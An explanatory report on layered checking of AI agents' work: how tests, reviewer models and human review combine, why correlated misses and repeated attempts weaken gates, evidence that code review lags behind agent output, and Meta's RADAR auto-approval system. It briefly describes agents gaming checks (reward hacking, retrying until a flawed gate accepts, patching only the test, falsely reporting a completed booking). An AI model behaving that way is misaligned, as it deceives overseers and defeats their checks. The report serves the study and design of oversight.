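# Layered checking of AI agents' work, and whether human reviewers can keep up

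## How layers of checking combine

Layered checking means passing work through several checks in turn before anyone relies on it. Organisations now apply it to the output of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to finish a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the program and submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change for review before it joins the main code. Other agents produce a research summary, a mathematical proof or a report of a security flaw.

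Each check in the series is a layer. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, so software does much of the checking and a person approves all or part of what remains. This can fail if the person falls behind or keeps up only by reading less. It can also fail if the agent has learned to satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call gaming or reward hacking. In either case, the amount of damage depends on how the layers combine, which can mostly be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

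### The usual layers

Automated tests and rule checks normally come first. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. A rule check looks for something the organisation requires or forbids, such as a password left in a file. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes these checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when valid work takes an unexpected form.

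The next layer is often a reviewer model, a separate AI model that inspects the agent's work and accepts it, rejects it or comments on it. It can check things that no test covers, such as whether a summary follows from its sources. But it costs more than a test and may give different verdicts on the same work, so Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts.

The next layer is the human checkpoint, where a person must approve the work before it continues or is released. After release, the organisation can still find faults through crash reports, monitoring of the live system, and complaints. Some teams release a change to a small share of users first (a "canary") and watch for problems. Unlike the earlier layers, these checks reflect real use, but they catch a fault only after it has reached somebody. For a high-risk code change, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics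 of agent-written software, suggests using nearly all the layers: automatic analysis of the code, tests from both agents and people, security checks, review by whoever owns that part of the code, and a canary.

Layers also differ in what they check. An agent that books flights may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A check on the agent's message would miss this error, which a check on the database would catch. Anthropic's engineers compare the whole stack to the Swiss cheese model of safety engineering, in which every slice has holes and the next slice covers them, so an error gets through only where the holes line up.

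### What makes a check more than advice

An agent can reread its own work and pronounce it good, and many do. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a proposed design for agents, set out four conditions that a check must meet before they will count it as verification:

- The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- The verdict binds. Ordinary program code enforces it, and the agent cannot proceed past a rejection.
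- Each verifier inspects the work at one level only (the whole request, the plan, or a single step), so that a rejection shows where the fault arose.
- The number of rejections has a limit. Once the agent reaches it, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

By this standard, a reviewer model whose comments the agent may ignore is an adviser, and so is a person who hears about a change after it has gone live. A checker can also be more or less separate from the worker. Afoud and Wu used the same model as worker and judge in their own trial, and they concede that this technically met their condition but hardly served its purpose, since both had the same blind spots.

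Afoud and Wu call a deterministic check a gate and put it ahead of any model, because it costs nothing to run and the model then receives only work that has passed. A gate gives the same result every time, but it passes any error its rule doesn't cover. In one of their examples, an agent had to find an explorer's son by linking four facts. It picked the wrong navigator at the second step, and every later step built on that mistake. Each step's answer passed because it was non-empty, of the expected type and present in the source text, but no gate checked whether the steps fitted together. For code, they say that no gate can determine whether a patch fixes the reported issue or only the test that came with it.

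The trial is weak evidence. It covered 47 runs on five questions with one small model. The agent answered none of ten questions without checks, and eight with gates but no separate planning step. However, the checked versions also included a mechanism that stopped the agent from repeating actions, and Afoud and Wu accept that this alone could explain much of the difference. The four conditions are useful as a definition regardless of the trial's results.

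A different way to sort checks is by how objective they are. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks them on a five-level ladder, strongest first:

| Level | Kind of check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic | An assertion, a program's exit code, a match with a known correct output |
| 2 | Rule or constraint | A style checker, a required format, a written policy |
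| 3 | Delayed field truth | Slower tests, a deployment, a customer's response |
| 4 | Model as judge | A model that scores the work against a rubric |
| 5 | Human checkpoint | A person who approves |

Human review is at the bottom of this ranking, although Anthropic's engineers call human grading the gold standard for quality. The two rankings measure different things. A good reviewer can see that the agent misunderstood the task from the start, which an exit code can't show. But each review takes time, and another reviewer might not have approved the same work. Macedo describes the human checkpoint as supervision, not automated verification.

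Practice seems to follow the ladder. Macedo reviewed a public library of fifty "loops", reusable instructions that have an agent work, check the result and try again. Seventy percent relied mainly on checks at levels 1 and 2, and only one loop relied mainly on a person. Still, 36% included human approval somewhere, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or visible to outsiders. This is one author's reading of one catalogue, but it suggests that people are used mainly to approve irreversible actions, while automated checks test whether the work is correct.

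### False accepts and false rejects

A check can accept bad work (a false accept) or reject good work (a false reject). False rejects are easy to overlook because they look like failures of the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grading program had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and made the set-up around the model less restrictive, the model scored 95%.

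The two error rates together fix how much a check can do. Suppose it accepts a share *g* of good work and a share *a* of bad work. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on reliability, gives the result in terms of odds, the ratio of good work to bad:

odds after the check = (*g* / *a*) × odds before the check

Passing a check that accepts 95% of good work and 10% of bad work multiplies the odds that the work is good by 9.5. If 80% of an agent's work is good, the odds rise from 4:1 to 38:1, and about 97% of accepted work is good. If only 20% is good, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 2.4:1, and about 30% of accepted work is bad. A check can therefore have a good record on easy tasks and a poor one on hard tasks, even if it accepts the same shares of good and bad work on both.

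Many checks can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, and one reviewer model referred 47 of them. Counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the model that referred most. The right way to count depends on whether someone reads the referrals, and Yang had no data on that.

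### When misses coincide

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of defects. If the misses are independent, the chance that a defect slips past all three is the product of the separate chances:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Two layers are statistically independent when one missing a defect does not change the chance that the other misses it too. In practice, a check is independent when the things that cause the agent to make mistakes, or other checks to miss them, do not make that check more likely to miss them.

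Now suppose that 5% of defects are invisible to all three layers, perhaps because the specification never mentioned them. Each layer still misses 10% overall, made up of the shared 5% and another 5% of its own. Only about 0.01% of defects get past all three layers through their separate misses, but the shared 5% always gets through. Together the layers miss about 5%, some fifty times the 0.1% expected from multiplying their miss rates, and a fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely reduce it. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal this, because the individual miss rates are the same in both cases.

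The question of whether people working separately make independent mistakes predates AI agents. In the 1980s, builders of aircraft, railway and reactor systems were adopting or considering N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side and the majority output is used, so each version in effect checks the others. The case for this method rested on multiplying the versions' failure rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

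Twenty-seven students at two American universities were told not to confer, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's blog post on the experiment, *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently, given how often each failed by itself. Knight and Leveson's test statistic put the observed count about 100 standard deviations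 above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The shared faults had ordinary causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson hypothesized that compilers and tests may remove the idiosyncratic mistakes first, so the mistakes left for later layers of checking are disproportionately the ones that everybody makes.

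Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single small program, and they said that N-version programming might still be worth doing, though with less benefit than the theory predicted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they objected that some proponents of the method had misdescribed their work. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs. They again found more joint failures than expected (429 rather than 115), but a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

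Layered checks on agents should be of different kinds. In Yang's data, a set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and a reviewer model missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two reviewer models that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, well above the 1.1% expected on the same assumption. A layer's performance on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth caught nothing that a panel of three reviewer models had let through. These figures come from a fixed collection of actions, with nobody adapting to the checks. On a set of cases from a less familiar domain, the rules missed more than half.

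### What repeated attempts do

The arithmetic so far has each piece of work meet the checks once. Agents, though, can try again, and cheaply. If a gate wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad submissions, a bad submission fails to get through with probability 1 − *a*, and *k* independent ones all fail with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

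With a false accept rate of 2%, one try succeeds 2% of the time, ten tries 18% and fifty tries about 64%. The agent need not be looking for a weakness. It only has to keep submitting until something passes. (Benchmark makers use the same formula for a happier purpose: with the chance of a correct answer in place of *a*, it gives "pass@k", the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts.)

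In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic check gives the same verdict on identical work, so submitting that work fifty times gives it no better chance of passing than submitting it once. An agent that learns from each rejection, or that was rewarded in training for passing the same check, can pass more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

When an agent retries until an attempt passes, the accepted answer is also more likely to be wrong on harder tasks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), an analysis of what such set-ups cost, derives the chance that the first accepted attempt is wrong as the probability that a single attempt is wrong and accepted, divided by the probability that it is accepted. Suppose a gate accepts 95% of good attempts and 2% of bad ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is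 right once in a hundred tries, about 68% are. With unlimited tries, both tasks end in an accepted answer, and an outside observer can't tell the two acceptances apart. If the gate rejected half of the good attempts on the harder task instead of 5%, the share of wrong answers would rise to about 80%, because the agent would make more bad attempts before a good one was accepted.

This is the strongest reason for Afoud and Wu's limit on rejections. If the gate passes 2% of bad submissions, an agent with three tries has about a 6% chance of getting one through. After three rejections, the agent has to report failure.

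Another remedy is to repeat the check, which people sometimes confuse with generating a new answer. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes repeated independent checks of one fixed answer, which can make the verdict more reliable, from drawing new answers, which is a search for one that passes. Repeating the check helps only if its errors vary from one run to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models each candidate answer as having its own probability of being accepted. If a wrong answer is convincing enough that a reviewer model accepts it 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will accept it 78% of the time, so the extra runs make the mistake more likely.

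### The pace of human review

Tests and reviewer models can run in parallel on more machines. A person cannot, and this makes the human checkpoint a queue. In the simplest model changes arrive at random, one reviewer handles them one at a time, and the time per review varies at random around an average. If the reviewer can finish *μ* changes a day and *λ* arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the decision on it is

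1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days

If a reviewer can check 20 changes a day, the average delay is a quarter of a day when 16 changes arrive daily and a full day when 19 do. That increase of less than a fifth in arrivals quadruples the delay and raises the average number of changes with the reviewer from four to 19. At 20 or more arrivals a day, there is no stable average. At 25, the backlog grows by five changes a day for as long as that rate lasts.

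Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output. The average wait before a review begins is the product of three factors, where *ρ* is the fraction of capacity in use and *c*² measures how unevenly review times are spread:

wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

The middle factor matters because errors that escape review come back later as repair work for the same people. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked examples, which uses illustrative numbers rather than workplace measurements, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from an hour to 0.85 hours. Waits are still longer than under fully manual work until the team is busy about three-quarters of the time, because a few long repairs delay every task queued behind them.

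Earlier layers reduce the reviewer's load only by rejecting changes, so if nine in ten changes pass the tests, nine in ten still reach the person. *Beyond Code Generation* argues that having someone read every line limits the agents' output to the speed of human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, includes a proof that capping daily review time protects reviewers from overload but does not by itself stop the backlog from growing. To stop that growth, the organisation must admit less work to review. If submissions double every year and review capacity stays the same, a team that began by reading everything can read half after one year and an eighth after three. The rest must wait indefinitely, be turned away, or go out without human review.

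Reviewers may make this adjustment themselves before any manager does. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when delaying the rest of the queue does more harm, and lower when mistakes do more harm or the reviewer is better at finding them. Making risky drafts more common in the model lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error, which the reviewer would previously have read properly, would then go through after only a glance.

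## Human code review after firms adopt coding agents

When agents produce more code than reviewers can read, the queue can grow, reviewers can read each change less closely, or managers can move people from writing code to reviewing it. The queueing formulas don't show which of these happens at real firms. The most detailed evidence comes from two Harvard economists, who compared the engineering records of several hundred firms before and after the firms adopted coding agents. After adoption, reviews took longer, reviewers sent more work back, and the amount of finished software grew much less than the amount of code.

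### Records from several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. Jellyfish combines a client's personnel data, calendars, code activity on GitHub (where programmers store and review code), tasks in Jira (where teams list work and mark it done), and use of AI tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton could therefore follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

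A version of their paper dated 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The latest version, dated 14 November, covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) set out the paper's main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a blog post on software development.

Chen and Stratton use a "staggered difference-in-differences" design to separate the effect of agents from other changes at the same time, such as hiring or a new product, which a simple before-and-after comparison would include. Suppose firm A adopts agents in January 2025 and firm B a year later. During 2025, A's pull requests rise from 100 a month to 140, and B's from 100 to 110. Because B had no agents that year, its increase of 10 estimates how much A's pull requests would have risen without them. The estimated effect of agents is therefore 40 − 10 = 30 pull requests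 a month. "Staggered" means that firms adopt at different dates, so B can serve as a comparison for A until B adopts agents. The final estimate combines many such comparisons.

The method works only if A and B would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. This is plausible, but observational data can't prove it. A firm that hurries agents through procurement may also be reorganising its engineering in other ways, and the estimates would include the effects of those changes.

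The table compares the two versions. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
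| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished work (resolved Jira issues) | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Teams resolve a Jira issue once the code for it is running in the live product, so the number of resolved issues is a fairly good measure of finished work. Issues might have become bigger, in which case the count would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton checked this in the August version by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

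The estimate for finished work changed the most between versions. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%, and in November their central estimate was 13.7%. The five extra months of data cover newer agents, but the set of firms also changed, so the cause of the shift is unclear. Even in November, code grew about three times as much as finished work.

When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version covering 500 companies, it wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. But by August, Chen and Stratton had found that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, while the average size of a pull request did not change significantly.

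All of these firms pay for engineering analytics. As Woodruff points out, they are probably more disciplined than average, and review may have fared worse at other firms. Jellyfish checked the manuscript before release, but only for confidential information.

### The rubber-stamp claim

Woodruff's post partly retracted an argument Woodruff had made two days earlier. The argument was that when output triples, reviewers can either spend all their time on review or approve changes as a formality, and that most teams end up doing the second. If reviewers at the firms in the Jellyfish data had done this, they should have approved changes faster, with fewer comments and requests for changes, and more faults should have reached users.

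The records show nearly the opposite. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Comments and requests for changes also increased. The estimated change in bug reports per developer was slightly negative but not significant. Woodruff withdrew the claim about most teams.

So the typical firm in this sample kept reviewing code, but it is less certain that its reviewers read more carefully. Systems like GitHub record when a review starts and ends, but not how long anyone spends reading. A pull request that goes back to its author twice may take three days to approve even if reviewers spend only ten minutes reading it.

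Review labour is a better guide. Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. But reviewers also had 35.7% more pull requests, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06). This figure is rough because the two estimates may not have the same basis, but it suggests that most of the extra labour went into covering more pull requests rather than examining each one more closely.

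The 35% rise in comments has a similar weakness, because AI review tools may have written most of the added comments. Nearly 80% of the firms in the August version had used these tools by March 2026, and the tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes their comments, and the same share applies at firms with agents, every 100 comments became 135, with about 31 written by the tools and 104 by people, hardly more than people wrote before.

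The rise in requests for changes is harder to dismiss, but it could reflect worse drafts or stricter standards. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, the firm began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person on that engineer's project could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this lengthens reviews and may increase requests for changes even if the code is no worse.

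The bug figures are only partly reassuring. They count Jira tickets, so they include only faults that somebody noticed and reported. An outage that stops the whole service may produce one ticket, the same as a misaligned button, and the paper has no data on outages. Ticket counts also can't be used to measure how many flaws reviewers missed, which requires experiments with known flaws.

The wait for a reviewer grew by 60%, even though review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests. The most likely reason is that reviewers are not interchangeable. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so each part of a system has its own short list of reviewers and its own queue. If a project's only approver checks it once a week, engineers with spare time on other teams can't shorten the wait.

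### Why finished work lags behind code

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how much code engineers produce and the quality of the drafts, and either change can make review a bottleneck. A rough calculation with the August figures shows the combined effect, assuming that every returned pull request needs exactly one more round of review. Before agents, 100 pull requests needed 113 rounds. Afterwards, there are 123 pull requests and a quarter of them are returned, so reviewers face about 154 rounds. Their load has risen by 36%, compared with the 23% that volume alone would have added.

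Chen and Stratton write that if the problem is quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". An additional qualified reviewer can do a second round of review whatever made it necessary, so Pipeline Mag goes too far when it concludes from their statement that adding reviewers treats the wrong cause. But better drafts would remove the need for that second round.

Chen and Stratton also use the model to project software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These simulations assume that present trends in coding continue over that period. Woodruff worries about how executives will interpret these results. A firm can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or it can raise the threshold for automatic approval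 and set a target for time to merge. Either approach lowers the average approval time, and the difference may show only months later, when something breaks.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, another group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), tried to measure a simple explanation for the levelling-off. They combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. Other changes between the two years could affect the comparison, but the economists found no difference in trend between the groups before adoption, and they also tested the method on coding tools without AI. Demirer and Musolff are paid research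 consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows developers' activity after they have adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
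| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users receive, rose by only 30%. In newer figures from Pipeline Mag, covering more than 500,000 developers, commits rose by 240%, projects by 80% and releases again by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

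Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to "weak links", the human stages that AI has not sped up. They summarise the strength of this effect with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI supplies and the human effort that the next stage adds. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. At infinity, either input can fully replace the other. At 0.25, if human effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI output, a cost-minimising firm cuts its ratio of human effort to AI output by only 0.25%.

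A small example shows what this does to output. Let *A* be the code that reaches reviewers and *H* the effort they put in, with both equal to 1 at the start. In the standard formula, with equal weights for simplicity and an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25.

| Code reaching reviewers | Review effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
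| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If firms also increase review effort by half, doubling the code raises output by 68%. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code alone would have raised output by 41%. The gain also shrinks with each further stage. If the 21% gain feeds into a second stage with the same formula and unchanged human effort, output there rises by about 9%.

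This fits the data, but the data do not isolate the effect of code review. Much of the shrinkage in the first table happens between lines of code and commits, before there is a pull request to review. Between pull requests and releases, people also decide what is worth releasing and when. A team that releases once a month can put twice as much into each release without changing the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues have good evidence that extra code turns into much less extra product, but Chen and Stratton have better evidence that review is one of the reasons, because they observed reviews directly.

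### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed others at the company in July and August 2026, emailing 28,130 people and using 2,590 responses (9%). With a response rate that low, people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth took part as an intern there.

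Respondents who had found it difficult to keep up with reviews outnumbered those who had not by 3.4 to 1. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review code, and 93% had seen an automated reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of this use and exposure, and found that none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The interviews suggest that this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

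Yet 68% of the same respondents said that AI had made their reviewing faster, against 11% who said slower, and 78% said that it had improved the quality. The two results are compatible if the number and size of pull requests grew faster than the time per review fell. The tools also create work. More than half of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said that the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.

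However, the test could miss a modest benefit where almost everyone uses AI review, because there are few non-users to compare them with. The survey is good evidence that a company can adopt AI review almost universally and still have reviewers who can't keep up, but it can't show how much worse the backlog would be without the tools.

These developers' answers suggest a worse problem with rubber-stamping than the Jellyfish records do. About a third (35%) said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Since AI-assisted writing began, this had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. More than half felt more drained by reviewing and had less patience for it. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said that authors in a hurry want approval rather than a review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a paper on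 human review of agents' code, likewise describes rising approval and declining scrutiny.

Both accounts may be accurate. If drafts contain more obvious faults, a firm can return twice as many pull requests as before even while its reviewers feel that they are skimming. In the survey, 40% said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% said they saw it less often. Such code may pass its tests and fix the reported problem while breaking something elsewhere. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that damaged the way nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed the damage only after the change had gone in. Reviewers who skim will miss this kind of fault most often, and they may be missing it even when they request more changes than before.

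Newman and colleagues also found that reviewers have lost some of the cues they used to decide where to look. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less rigorously. Now they often can't tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or even read, and one interviewee said that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Among respondents, 49% said that authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common, and 26% said less common. If reviewers learn less than they used to from the first glance in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, they must either read more drafts properly or let more errors through.

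The survey and the firm records differ on the size of pull requests. Pull requests did not grow significantly in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, but 60% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said they encountered oversized ones more often, and 13% said less often. The results may differ because the survey covers one company, some months after the August data end. Reviewers may also remember a few enormous pull requests that barely change the average.

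Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies among those they had used or seen, leaving aside AI review itself.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
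| Authors ask for review only once the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large or complex pull requests | 18% | 11% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Most of these remedies move work from the reviewer to the author. Blocking large pull requests is rare, but about six in ten of the people who had seen it ranked it in their top two, compared with about a third of those who had seen extra people or hours added. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any remedy shortened queues or caught more faults. But the opinions are consistent with the queueing arithmetic, in which a team can stop a backlog from growing by sending less to review, and with Chen and Stratton's finding that many drafts arrive needing repair.

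### Public projects

More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, according to GitHub figures reported by EconoTimes (2026). There were 110 million of these pull requests, about six times as many as in March, when they made up 17% of the total. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months.

In public projects, approval has been faster for at least some agents' work, the opposite of the pattern at the firms in the Jellyfish data. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on public GitHub, found that those from OpenAI's Codex got through review about ten times faster than people's. The paper questions how deep such reviews could be. Reviewers rejected agents' pull requests more often than people's. They also closed the rejected ones faster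 than people's for every agent in the study except Devin.

The contrast comes partly from what the researchers compared. The GitHub study compared agents' pull requests with people's, while Chen and Stratton followed all the pull requests at a firm, by people and agents alike. Agents may get smaller and easier tasks, which lead to pull requests that any reviewer would approve quickly. A firm can approve those in minutes and still have a longer average wait, because the rest of the queue has grown.

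The projects also differ. Many public repositories belong to one person, who gives the agent its task, looks over the result and merges it without needing a colleague's approval. The pull request may be little more than a way of saving the work. In larger public projects, maintainers are often volunteers who can close a stranger's submission without explanation. A firm usually requires a second person to approve each change, and someone's job depends on the product working. The approval requirement creates the queue that Chen and Stratton measured, and a project without it may have neither a queue nor any review.

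Organisations disagree about whether to keep requiring human review of code. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and from the security organisation OWASP call for human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." At a mid-sized company whose managers ordered staff to double their output with AI, the review load grew with output, and AI review largely replaced human review. Meta has tried to reduce its own review backlog by automatically approving only changes it considers low-risk.

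## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

Tests and reviewer models usually reduce the number of changes people must review only by rejecting some. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also lets software give some changes final approval, so nobody has to read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Meta employees, describes the system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

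Meta's reviewers had fallen behind, like those at many of the firms in the Jellyfish data. In one year, the average change landed (added to the main code) by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures cover the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

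### One change's route through RADAR

At Meta, a change such as deleting an unused function may come from RACER, an agent that works from "runbooks", which are prewritten prompts, each for one kind of task. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without revisions by a person.

RADAR first sorts each change by its source, which decides how strict the later checks are. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, but these are typical:

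| Source of the change | Risk score must be among the | Reviewer model reads each change | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script with no AI | No limit | No | People have approved the script |
| AI-generated bulk edit | Safest 20% | Yes | People have approved the set-up |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | Clean record, daily cap |
| Other RACER runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | Clean record, daily cap |
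| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | Eligible author |

The deletion comes from a runbook, so RADAR checks that runbook's record over the last 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents (serious faults in the live product). It also needs few reverts (changes that engineers later undid), few rejections by people, and enough landed changes to judge it by. RADAR can therefore treat identical edits from two runbooks differently if one has a history of reverts. Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with the best records.

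The system next applies fixed rules about the code itself. Then a machine-learned model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. If the runbook is on the approved list, the deletion passes when its score falls in the safer half of changes. Because this threshold is relative, half of all changes would still pass if Meta recalculated it every month and every change became twice as risky.

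A reviewer model then reads the code and sorts each edit into categories Meta considers safe, such as removing dead code, reformatting, adding log messages and adding tests, or risky, such as large structural changes and security flaws. The model approves the change only if it finds every edit safe and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. A rating of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of such changes are safe.

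Deterministic checks, such as builds and tests, run last. The approved deletion then waits for a set time before landing, and a person can still reject it during the wait. If one use of RADAR causes an incident, engineers can pause automation for that use.

Changes that always go to a person include those to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the US law on financial reporting), and any code whose owners require additional review. Meta permanently blocks runbooks that have caused certain incidents or target sensitive areas. It also blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that no agent can alter the testing machinery unsupervised. That rule is based on the runbook's name, and the reviewer model still treats added tests as a sign that a change is safe.

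Changes written by people go through two stages. The first lets the author land the change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. The second applies stricter criteria and can waive that later review too. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

One of Meta's organisations has relaxed the risk threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score has effectively no influence, and it relies on the reviewer model instead. For those changes, RADAR has one fewer layer of checking than in the general description.

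### How well the risk score works

Meta first built the score for "code freezes", periods such as the Christmas shopping season when it had restricted changes to avoid outages. By 2025 the score had 19 uses, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025). During one partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked.

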